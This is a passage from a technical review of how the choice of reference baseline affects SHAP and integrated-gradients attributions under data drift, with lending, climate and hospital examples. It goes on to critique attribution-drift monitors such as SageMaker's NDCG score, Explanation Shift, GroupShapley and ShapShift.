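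The claim about proxies is more worrying. John finds that loan amount, credit score and income are statistically associated with race, and that these features became less prominent in the adaptive explanations. John counts this as reducing the risk of hidden bias. But if the model hasn't changed, it uses loan amount exactly as before, and making loan amount less prominent in the explanation only makes a possible bias harder to find.

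In another check, cutting an applicant's credit score by 10% raised the predicted default risk by about 0.05, and raising the score by 10% lowered the risk by about 0.035. These responses are sensible, but they describe the model and would be the same with any background.

### What stability can't measure

A lender could get perfect stability by printing the same list of importance scores every year without looking at the model. The cosine, tau and overlap would all be 1. When a model or population really changes, a correct explanation may have to change too, and a stability score counts that against it. (A sudden change in the attributions can still be a useful alarm.)

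Cosine similarity is also insensitive to changes in scores like these, which are all positive and dominated by a few large values. If credit score lost 30% of its importance in 2024 while loan amount and debt-to-income ratio kept theirs, the cosine for those three features would still be 0.995. Averaging absolute values also discards the signs, so an attribution that went from +0.20 to −0.20 for every applicant would leave the score unchanged.

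The ranking of references by stability can even reverse depending on whether the stability score compares global importance or individual explanations. In the earlier linear loan score example, suppose the model stays frozen while average income rises from 40 to 55 and average debt from 20 to 25. Incomes and debts are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 and 10.

| | Before the shift | After, fixed reference | After, moving reference |
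|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of income (average absolute attribution) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Importance of debt | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Income attribution for the applicant who earns 50 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

With the fixed reference, income seems to become 27% more important, only because current applicants are further from the old average. The moving reference removes this effect, which could explain part of John's result. But only the fixed reference leaves an individual applicant's explanation unchanged. John complains in the introduction that a borrower's explanation can change within six months even when the decision doesn't. A moving reference can cause this, and the yearly importance scores wouldn't reveal it.

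In the card-fraud study described earlier, Ozechi applied a frozen model to four successive periods and generated new explanations in each. The feature rankings were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighboring periods. But replacing the five highest-ranked features with typical values changed the model's score by 3.5% in the first period and 3.2% in the last, a relative fall of 9%. Ozechi reads this as a loss of fidelity. Some of the fall may have a simpler cause, because importance became more spread out and the top five's share of the total fell from about 18% to 17%. That could make the top five less influential even if the explanations were perfectly accurate.

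### Tests that could show an improvement

Stefanowski lists common properties that researchers use to score explanations automatically, including stability and identity, which requires identical examples to have identical explanations. Applied across time, identity would penalize even a well-chosen moving reference. Stefanowski also cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods that closely imitated a model still missed relevant features or weighted them incorrectly. He thinks there are too few benchmarks with known correct explanations and recommends building more, including with synthetic data.

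John's simulation would have suited a test with known answers, like the frozen-model experiment proposed earlier for artificial streams. A simulator can produce enough applicants to compute attributions against the 2024 population almost exactly, so a researcher could measure how much error a sliding window of a few hundred rows adds.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, derived their known answers from physics. They trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations derived from a simplified model of convection. They used the equations to calculate how a small change in each variable affects the future state. They then accumulated these effects along the line from a baseline to the current state, as integrated gradients does with a network's slopes.

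Each family of explanation methods agreed best with the physical answer built for it. Excluding one method that discards negative contributions, the sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer and 0.19 to 0.33 with an answer built for a different family. The signs were less informative, because they agreed with the matching answer 90% to 100% of the time and with the wrong one 65% to 76% of the time. Comparing attributions with physical answers would be a good way to check whether software computes attributions correctly for a stated baseline. The comparison can't show which baseline to choose, because the physical answer uses the same baseline as the method.

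Agreement was also worst in the calm parts of the system, where the network forecasts best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities. A low score may therefore mean the explanation correctly describes a network that has learned the physics badly. Similarly, a lender who monitors only accuracy wouldn't learn whether the model uses income sensibly.

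Higgs and colleagues are wary of scoring explanations by robustness, meaning how little they change when the input changes slightly. Near a tipping point, a small change in the input can have a large effect. They also criticize tests that alter important features one at a time, because the altered inputs may be physically impossible.

Interventional attributions have the same problem with unrealistic inputs, and drift can make it worse. With a 2015 background, SHAP runs the model on hybrids such as a 2024 loan amount with a 2015 income. To measure how often these hybrids are unrealistic, a lender could find the distance from each real recent row to its nearest neighbor, take the 99th percentile of those distances, and count the hybrids that are further than that from every real row. Comparing the counts for old and recent backgrounds would show how many unrealistic inputs are removed by updating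 the background. Some would remain, because combining the features of two current applicants can also produce an unrealistic applicant.

Automatic tests don't show whether anyone understands the explanation. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, of which only 5% focused explicitly on deeper evaluation. He also describes a survey by Frackowiak, in which 148 people chose between explanations of animal photographs. The three methods' different graphical styles had confused trial participants, so Frackowiak redrew all the explanations in one style. People with experience of such methods more strongly preferred ProtoPNet, which uses learned prototypes, while those without it preferred ACE, which looks for concepts in the images. However, the survey measured preference, and people can prefer a misleading explanation.

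A task with a right answer would be more useful for studying references. Researchers could show people "income: +0.20", computed against the old sample, and ask whether the applicant earns more than today's average applicant. In the loan example, the correct answer is no. Adding the label "compared with applicants in 2015" for some participants would show whether labeling an old reference works as well as replacing it.

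### Four baselines for one climate map

In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) kept the model and the input fixed, which avoids the main problem with the lending study. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model, with greenhouse gases following a high-emissions scenario after 2014. The simulations share the same outside influences on the climate but differ in their natural fluctuations, such as the timing of El Niño.

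Their network receives a map of one year's temperatures at 10,512 grid points from a single simulation, and predicts that year's global average temperature across all 80 simulations. To do this well, it has to separate the warming that the simulations share from the fluctuations in the one it receives. The researchers trained it on 70 simulations and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was 0.068°C.

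They then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for the 2022 map from the eightieth simulation, against four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output there | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions were largest | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific | Which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? |
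| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean | Which regions made 2022 cooler than 2025? |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific | Which regions made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? |

For a given baseline, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method. The Himalayas were among the most important regions when the baseline was 1850–1880 but not when it was zero, and the reverse was true of many parts of the deep tropics.

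The maps for 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 highlight many of the same places with opposite signs. We would expect this from a nearly linear network, because a region that warms strongly and has a large weight will stand out against both a cooler past and a warmer future. The polar regions contribute little to either map even though they warm a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be good evidence of the shared warming, but they don't test this.

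Their reading of the zero-baseline map is less convincing. They take it as a sign that the network has learned that heat in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0°C. But in a nearly linear network, a grid point's attribution is roughly its weight times its temperature in degrees Celsius, so a warm place can get a large attribution just because its temperature is far from zero, and a place at exactly 0°C gets none. If the temperatures had been in Fahrenheit, a zero baseline would have meant −18°C everywhere and the map would have looked different. The network was also never trained on a world at a uniform 0°C.

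The map for 2025 should also be read with caution. The simulation had a strong El Niño that year, and the attributions didn't highlight it, which suggests that the network ignores such fluctuations, as it should. But the predictions for 2022 and 2025 differ by 0.3°C, while the warming from 2022 to the last decades of the century averages about 0.04°C a year, or 0.12°C over three years. Some of the difference may therefore come from the weather in 2025 or from the network's error. Averaging several recent years would give a steadier baseline, just as a larger background sample does for a lender.

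Mamalakis and colleagues see the dependence on the baseline as an advantage, because it lets a researcher ask several questions about one prediction. Their experiment is good evidence that changing the reference alone can greatly change an explanation, although it covers only one map and one network. The results don't provide a ranking of the four baselines, because each is used for a different question.

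They add that classifiers need only one uninformative baseline because the classes already define the comparison, but that doesn't hold for lending. Merrick and Taly's rejected applicant got one explanation when compared with all applicants and another when compared with accepted ones, and both comparisons are useful.

### Baselines that nobody chose

Higgs and colleagues recommend starting from the scientific question, choosing a physically meaningful baseline for it, and reporting that baseline with every attribution. One of their examples for weather forecasts is an average that varies with the day of the year. This moving reference is unusual because it follows the seasons and repeats every year. Lenders with strong seasonal patterns could do the same by comparing December applicants with those from earlier Decembers, whereas a six-month sliding window would compare them mostly with summer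 and autumn applicants.

Two experiments show how much the choice of baseline matters in the Lorenz system, whose states trace out two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients assigned about equal importance to both lobes. When the baseline was instead a state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance was close to zero near that state and grew toward the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues write that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the baseline.

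In the other experiment, SHAP used only real states close to the one it was explaining. The result looked much like a sensitivity map, which shows how the forecast responds to small changes. As with VARSHAP, the explanation is then about the model's behavior near one case, not the average.

Some methods have a baseline that the user never picks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backward through a network, and the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient generally compare the input with zero. Researchers usually standardize their data first by subtracting each feature's average, which makes zero the training average. If a team recalculates those averages each time it retrains the model, the baseline moves, even if the team didn't intend it to. To keep the baseline fixed, the team would have to store the old averages and convert them to the new scale.

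### Records from hospitals and energy use

A limited literature search found no study in health or energy that used both an old and a new background to explain the same predictions from a frozen model. The closest studies also changed something besides the background.

*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024) tracks SHAP importance by month, but fits new models each month through five-fold nested cross-validation. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021) uses SHAP to study emergency department admissions during COVID-19, and suggests checking feature importance periodically by averaging attributions over a fixed period, so each average covers different patients. Both approaches can reveal a change, but neither isolates the effect of the reference.

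*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) compares a model trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data from before 2012 with one trained on the full dataset, and measures how similar their explanations are. This tests retraining and treats similar explanations as the goal, so it has the same limitation as John's stability scores.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, explain unusual electricity readings from a home and four other buildings. For each unusual reading, they use the 100 most similar periods in the training data as the background, giving important features more weight when measuring similarity. The resulting explanations were about 38% less variable on average than those using random backgrounds. The study did not compare old backgrounds with new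 ones.

The reduction doesn't show that the explanations are more accurate. Choosing the 100 most similar periods involves no random draw, which removes one source of variation. Similar periods also have similar feature values, so the attributions tend to be smaller and vary less. This could hide the cause of an anomaly. If cold weather explains a high reading and every background period was just as cold, temperature gets almost no credit. The software also searches only the training data, so it would have no good matches for a kind of day that first occurs after deployment.

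Hospital studies do show what happens when the mix of patients in the background changes. For a model that predicts mortality, *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compares a background in which 8.8% of patients died with one in which half did. The balanced background changed the ranking of the variables and removed 11 of the 14 points that had looked out of line with the general trend. The paper treats the tidier plot as an improvement, but the balanced background represents a hospital where half the patients die, and an odd-looking point can be a correct description of an unusual patient.

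Two other studies show how much attributions vary when researchers only redraw the background. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), which uses intensive-care records, the variance of the attributions to age fell from 153 with 100 background rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Under simple random sampling, a tenfold fall would be expected from 100 rows to 1,000, but the actual fall was nearly fourteenfold. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* tests a bedside model with ten redraws at each of five background sizes. Average agreement on the top five features rose from 0.776 with 25 rows to 0.869 with 100 and 0.882 with 200, then fell with 500. So if switching to a new 100-row background leaves about 87% of the top five features in place, the change is no larger than an ordinary redraw would produce.

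## Monitoring systems and the case for a fixed reference

Monitoring software checks whether a deployed model behaves differently from before. A recent reference can hide such a change because the reference shifts along with the data. For this reason, the attribution monitors below mostly compare new data with old data. Even with a fixed reference, a monitor can miss a change, because some of the scores computed from the reference discard the evidence it preserves.

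### A fall in income that a moving reference hides

In the earlier loan example, the score is 0.02 × income − 0.01 × debt. If a recession lowers every income by 10, including those in the recent background sample, the applicant who earned 50 and owed 20 now earns 40.

| | Before | After, fixed reference | After, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Base value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
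| Attribution to income | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Attribution to debt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the moving reference, the recession lowers the base value by 0.20 and leaves every applicant's attributions unchanged. With the fixed reference, it lowers every applicant's income attribution by 0.20. If the cutoff is 0.70, this applicant would have been approved before the recession and is rejected after it, but the income attribution under the moving reference is still +0.20.

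The masking is complete here because the shift lowers every output by the same amount. In a nonlinear model some attributions would usually change. But even then, a monitor that tracks each feature's average attribution learns nothing from a fully up-to-date interventional reference. Write $\phi_i(x;r)$ for the attribution to feature $i$ when row $x$ is explained against the single row $r$. Swapping the two rows reverses its sign:

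$$\phi_i(x;r)=-\phi_i(r;x).$$

When the explained rows and the reference rows come from the same population, the average Shapley attribution to every feature is zero. Adding feature $i$ to a set $S$ on the way from a reference row $r$ to an explained row $x$ reverses the step of adding it to the remaining features on the way from $x$ to $r$, and the Shapley formula gives both steps the same weight. Swapping the two rows therefore flips the sign of each attribution, and both orders are equally likely. So the average is zero before a shift and zero again once the reference rows come from the new population. Against a fixed sample of the old population, the average attributions add up to the change in the mean prediction.

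A moving reference that lags behind the data gives only a temporary signal. With the 100-row geometric reservoir described earlier, income attributions drop by 0.20 at first, but they are only about 0.07 below their old level after 100 new applicants and about 0.01 below it after 300. A team that relies on a monthly report could easily miss the dip.

### Comparing dates and reproducing old explanations

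Suppose an applicant's income attribution was +0.20 in March and is −0.10 in June. If the lender used one background sample throughout, the applicant's data or the model must have changed. If the lender also replaced the sample, the difference could also come from the new sample or from sampling noise.

A fixed reference also helps when an auditor asks the lender to recompute an old explanation. The lender needs the old model, the applicant's data, the background rows, and the settings of any random sampling. A moving reference also works if the lender saves a copy of the background rows with each explanation, but it's easy to overwrite the file instead.

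Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin point out in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) that attributions depend on the baseline, so whoever chooses it can bias the result.

### SageMaker's attribution-drift monitor

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building and running models, includes a monitor for changes in attributions. The monitor uses two fixed inputs, and the documentation uses the word "baseline" for both. The first is the usual SHAP baseline, which the user supplies as a list of rows or the address of a stored file, according to AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production*. If a team overwrites that file, the reference changes even though the settings look the same. The example uses a single row, the mean of the test data, so it has the weaknesses of a mean baseline described earlier. The second baseline is a set of global importance scores, computed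 once, that the monitor compares with later scores. In the example, these are averages of absolute SHAP values.

The comparison uses a ranking measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Let $a(f)$ be the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data, $f_1,\dots,f_m$ the features in order of their training attributions, and $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ the same features in order of their live attributions. Then

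$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the order hasn't changed, and the monitor raises an alert below 0.90. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the formula with a made-up college admissions model:

| Feature | Training attribution | Live attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
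| Grade point average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The live order is class rank, grades, SAT score. The numerator is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.716, and the denominator is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The score is therefore 0.69, well below 0.90, as it should be for a complete reversal.

Smaller changes can fail to trigger an alert, even when they change which feature is most important. If only the SAT score and grades swap ranks, for example, the score is 0.93. The score also depends only on the order of the live attributions, not their size. Class rank could rise from 0.05 to 0.49, and if the other two features did not change, the score would still be 1.

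The recession example shows how this can miss a change. If incomes and debts are normally distributed with standard deviations of 20 and 10, the average absolute attribution to income against the fixed reference rises from 0.32 to 0.36, and debt stays at 0.08. The order of the features is the same, so NDCG is 1 and there is no alert, although every applicant's score has dropped by 0.20. The average *signed* attribution to income goes from 0 to −0.20, which would be hard to miss, but taking absolute values removes the sign. SageMaker also offers the median of the SHAP values, which keeps the sign, but training medians are often close to zero when the baseline is the mean row, and NDCG then divides by a number close to zero.

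AWS closed the monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacing it with a set of open-source tools, which also use the training data as their reference. The page lists attribution drift among the tools' supported functions, but gives instructions only for monitoring data quality, model quality and bias. By default, one of the recommended pipelines sends an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted, so a fall in income alone wouldn't trigger an alert in a model with ten features.

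### A classifier for old and new attributions

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use the attributions themselves instead of their ranking. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for old rows that the model wasn't trained on, and label them 0.
2. Compute attributions for the new rows with the same model, and label them 1.
3. Train a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict the label from the attributions.
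4. Measure its AUC on rows held out from this training. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell old from new.
5. If the AUC is higher, use the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions have changed.

The theoretical argument, mentioned earlier, is that rows with different predictions must have different attributions. This holds only if both explanations share one base value, a condition that Mougan and colleagues don't state explicitly. A moving reference violates that condition. In the recession, the applicant's prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while the attributions stay at +0.20 and 0.

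For the same bell-shaped incomes, the old and new income attributions are half a standard deviation apart with a fixed reference, which gives the detector an AUC of about 0.64. With a moving reference, the AUC is 0.5. For comparison, if nothing had changed and the test set had 100 old and 100 new rows, the AUC would fall between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time.

Mougan and colleagues used a fixed reference in their experiments with tree models, although they don't present it as a choice. They ran the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees. According to SHAP's documentation, this version uses the number of training rows that went down each branch as its background, and the model file stores those counts.

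One experiment changed only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2, for a model trained on their product. With 50,000 rows in each sample, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two features detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. Another experiment shifted a feature that had no relation to the target. The attributions did not change, so a monitor based on them would have avoided a false alarm.

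*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan's later thesis, compares the detector with other indicators, including SageMaker's NDCG score. Each entry is the correlation between an indicator and the size of the shift introduced in the experiment. The first column of numbers comes from experiments in which the correlation between two features rises. For the other two columns, a growing share of the new data comes from an ethnic group absent from the training data.

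| Indicator | Feature correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NDCG of attributions | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

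The classifier on attributions is near the top of every column, but the distance between prediction distributions is never more than 0.03 behind. For the new group, simple tests on the inputs do just as well. NDCG does poorly, as the admissions example suggests it would. All these numbers measure how closely an indicator follows a straight line as the shift grows. They don't measure how small a shift it can detect or how often it raises a false alarm.

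The 0.18 for the classifier on inputs is probably due largely to the choice of classifier. A logistic regression detects differences in averages, and a change in correlation doesn't change the two features' averages. The attributions for a product of two features do change on average, because each is half the product, so a logistic regression can detect the change there. A detector made of decision trees might have found it in the raw inputs. If the model being explained is linear, each interventional attribution is the feature minus a constant, times the feature's weight, so a logistic regression on the attributions can do nothing that it couldn't do on the features the model uses.

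On US Census data, the thesis trains models on Californians in 2014 and applies the detector to each state in 2018. California itself had changed least, and Puerto Rico was generally the most different, with place of birth or citizenship as the main driver. (For the task of predicting long commutes, the preprint puts Puerto Rico first and the thesis puts Kansas first, so the results for individual states deserve some caution.)

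Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that, without outcomes, the detector can't reveal a change in the relation between inputs and target, or predict how much accuracy the model has lost.

### Attributing the shift itself

A manager who sees the average score fall wants to know which features caused it. The natural way to answer this is to explain the new data using the old data as the reference.

GroupShapley, from Shanbhag and colleagues, treats the whole new sample as the input and an old sample of the same size as the baseline. The players can be single features, or a feature within a group of rows, such as income among applicants under 30. To remove a player, the method replaces its values with those of matched rows in the old sample. The payoff measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. GroupIG does the same with integrated gradients, moving the entire old sample along a straight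 line to the new one, so it needs a model with usable gradients.

The simplest quantity to attribute is the difference between the mean predictions for the old and new rows. If the software averages over every pairing of old and new rows, each feature's result is its average interventional attribution for the new rows against the old sample. In the recession, income gets −0.20 and debt gets 0, which accounts for the whole fall in the base value.

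Shanbhag and colleagues also use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which sorts both sets of predictions and averages the absolute gaps between them. It can detect a change in spread that leaves the mean unchanged. But it ignores the direction of each gap, so it can hide the effects of features that offset each other. For example, the model $x+y-z$ outputs 0 at both the input $(1,2,3)$ and a baseline of zeros. The difference in means gives attributions of 1, 2 and −3, while the Wasserstein distance gives 0 for all three features.

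In their main test, a data bug changes "Springfield" to "springfield" in a salary model's inputs on the second of three days. The model then treats everyone as living in the other town, where its predicted salaries are $20,000 lower. GroupShapley correctly gave the largest attribution to location on the second day. So did a rival method, which trains a classifier to tell old rows from new and ranks features by how much the classifier relies on them. The researchers then added a second drift, in years of experience, each of which adds only $100 to the predicted salary. The rival method now gave the largest attribution to experience, while GroupShapley still gave it to location.

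This is a single artificial example, but the failure is general, and a classifier trained on attributions partly shares it. Multiplying a feature by a small weight doesn't make its old and new values harder to tell apart. The AUC can therefore be high when the predictions have barely moved, unless the classifier's penalty on large coefficients prevents this. An attribution of the shift is in the units of the prediction, so a feature whose change barely affects the prediction gets a small attribution.

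*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of answer in terms of subgroups. Suppose a decision tree predicts 0.2 for unemployed applicants, 0.5 for employed applicants with low incomes, and 0.9 for other employed applicants. The share of applicants who are employed falls from 80% to 60%, and the share of employed applicants who have low incomes falls from 50% to 25%.

| Employed share | Low-income share among the employed | Mean prediction |
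|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.60 |
| New | Old | 0.50 |
| Old | New | 0.68 |
| New | New | 0.56 |

The Shapley value for employment is ½ × [(0.50 − 0.60) + (0.56 − 0.68)] = −0.11, and for income it is ½ × [(0.68 − 0.60) + (0.56 − 0.50)] = +0.07. Together they account for the fall of 0.04, which looks minor because two larger changes partly cancel. Bewley and colleagues use conditional shares because they can change one without changing the others. Directly changing the share of people who are employed and have low incomes would force some other share to change.

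For a single tree, the explanation is complete. In a random forest, one tree's splits don't determine the forest's prediction, so ShapShift adds an "unexplained" term for changes in the forest's average prediction within each leaf of the chosen tree. It tries every tree and keeps the one with the smallest unexplained share. In a forest of 100 trees for breast cancer diagnosis, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. For a neural network, ShapShift grows a substitute tree designed to keep the unexplained term small.

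Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between states and years in US Census data, covering employment, income, health insurance, moving house and commuting. The unexplained share averaged under 6% for every type of model. The attributions had median correlations above 0.998 with the effect of reweighting the data so that one subgroup's share took its new value. Two methods that pair old and new rows by optimal transport scored 0.875 and 0.755 and took about ten times as long.

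The comparison favors ShapShift somewhat, because the methods were tested on different tasks. ShapShift had to predict the effect of reweighting subgroups, which is nearly what it computes, while the other two had to predict the effect of moving individual rows. The low unexplained share for forests may also be misleading, because it is a net figure. A rise in one leaf can cancel a fall in another, and picking the best of 100 trees will tend to favor trees where this happens by chance. This is less of a worry for the neural networks, because the rule for growing their trees adds up the absolute changes.

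### Stable rankings and rising error rates

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, warn that attributions can look stable while a model gets worse. They trained random forests and boosted trees, froze them, and compared the lists of the most important features, ranked by average absolute TreeSHAP value, before and after adding noise to the test data. They also trained models on US consumer spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, with no added noise.

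| Data and change | Model | AUC before and after | Overlap of top five | Features with the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 94.7, 84.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic, Gaussian noise | Boosted trees | 96.0, 84.0 | 67% | 80% |
| Synthetic, uniform noise | Random forest | 94.7, 90.8 | 67% | 80% |
| Crime rates, uniform noise | Boosted trees | 89.4, 81.4 | 67% | 20% |
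| Consumer spending, 2020 | Random forest | 85.9, 84.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Consumer spending, 2020 | Boosted trees | 85.6, 82.9 | 67% | 40% |

The first row is the striking one, with a loss of ten points and no change in the top five. It isn't the rule, however. In the full results, the AUC fell by more than five points in five cases, and the top five stayed exactly the same in two of them. (Two other entries, an overlap of 55.56% and a rank agreement of 33%, are impossible for lists of five.)

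Zafar and colleagues describe LIME, not TreeSHAP, when they explain the stability by saying that TreeSHAP perturbs the data around one row and fits a simple model there. The SHAP documentation describes TreeSHAP as a "fast and exact method" for tree models. It works through the trees' branches and compares the row it explains with the whole reference, including rows far from it.

They also never state which reference they used. If they gave the software no background data, it used the training counts stored in the trees, so the reference was fixed. If they passed in the noisy test set, the reference moved. The results therefore aren't evidence for or against either kind of reference.

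The design of the noise may explain the pattern better. Zafar and colleagues normalized the numerical features, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If normalizing gave every feature a standard deviation of 1, the noise would raise the average absolute attribution of each feature in a linear model by roughly the same factor, $\sqrt2$, and the ranking wouldn't change. Their uniform noise multiplied each feature by a different random factor, which can easily reorder a ranking and often did in their experiments. Accuracy falls under both kinds of noise because the inputs no longer match the outcomes, which attributions don't use.

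The most serious result came from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, after the researchers added drift to age and race. Among people who did not reoffend, the random forest wrongly flagged 70% of the protected group, up from 38%, and 36% of the privileged group, up from 10%. The gap between the groups widened by about 6.5 points, though the ratio between their rates fell from 3.7 to 1.9. Age wasn't among the top five features before or after the drift, so a list of top features gave no warning.

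Signed averages of the same attributions might have detected the change. If wrongful flags rose that much in both groups while overall accuracy fell by only about four points, the model must have been flagging many more people, and its average predicted risk had almost certainly risen. With a fixed reference, the signed average attributions must add up to that rise, and computing them separately for each group would show where it was larger. Rankings of absolute values can't show the rise or how it differed between groups. John's lending study found similar limits in stability scores. The monitor would still need outcomes to determine whether the extra flags were wrong.

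FMMO combines TreeSHAP with a test for input drift, an accuracy estimate based on the model's confidence, and a decision tree refitted to imitate the model on the new data. It flags the model for an audit if any of these changes enough. It did so in all 22 cases, including one where the AUC stayed at 75.7. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms, but they did not test FMMO on unchanged data, so how often it would flag a model unnecessarily is unknown.

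### Using both references

The masking problem doesn't force a lender to give up current comparisons. The lender can compute attributions against a fixed sample and a recent one, and report both base values next to them. The totals fit together exactly:

$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f]=\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f]\bigr).$$

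In the recession, the equation becomes 0 = 0.20 − 0.20, because the applicant is 0.20 above today's average, which is 0.20 below the old one. For a linear model, the same equation holds for each feature, with GroupShapley's attribution of the shift as the last term. When features interact, the equation is guaranteed only for the totals across features.

Reporting the base value with a moving reference would reveal this recession, but it can miss other changes. Suppose every income rises by 15 and every debt by 30. The income change adds 0.30 to each score and the debt change subtracts 0.30, so no score changes. The moving attributions and the moving base value also stay the same. The change appears only with the fixed reference, where income attributions rise by 0.30 and debt attributions fall by 0.30. A lender would want to know this because the model now relies on two large opposing effects,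 and if its estimate of either is wrong, the errors will grow.

The second reference roughly doubles the computing time for SHAP if it is used for every applicant, but a random sample of current applicants is enough to estimate the averages. The lender also has to allow for noise in the base values. In the loan example, two samples of 100 rows from the same population would usually have base values within 0.11 of each other, so noise could easily explain a fall of 0.05 but probably not one of 0.20.

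A fixed sample eventually needs replacing, because combining its rows with those of current applicants produces increasingly unrealistic inputs. When the lender replaces it, perhaps when validating a new model, it helps to explain the same applicants against both the old and new samples. The difference between the two sets of attributions shows how much of any jump in the monitoring record comes from the replacement.
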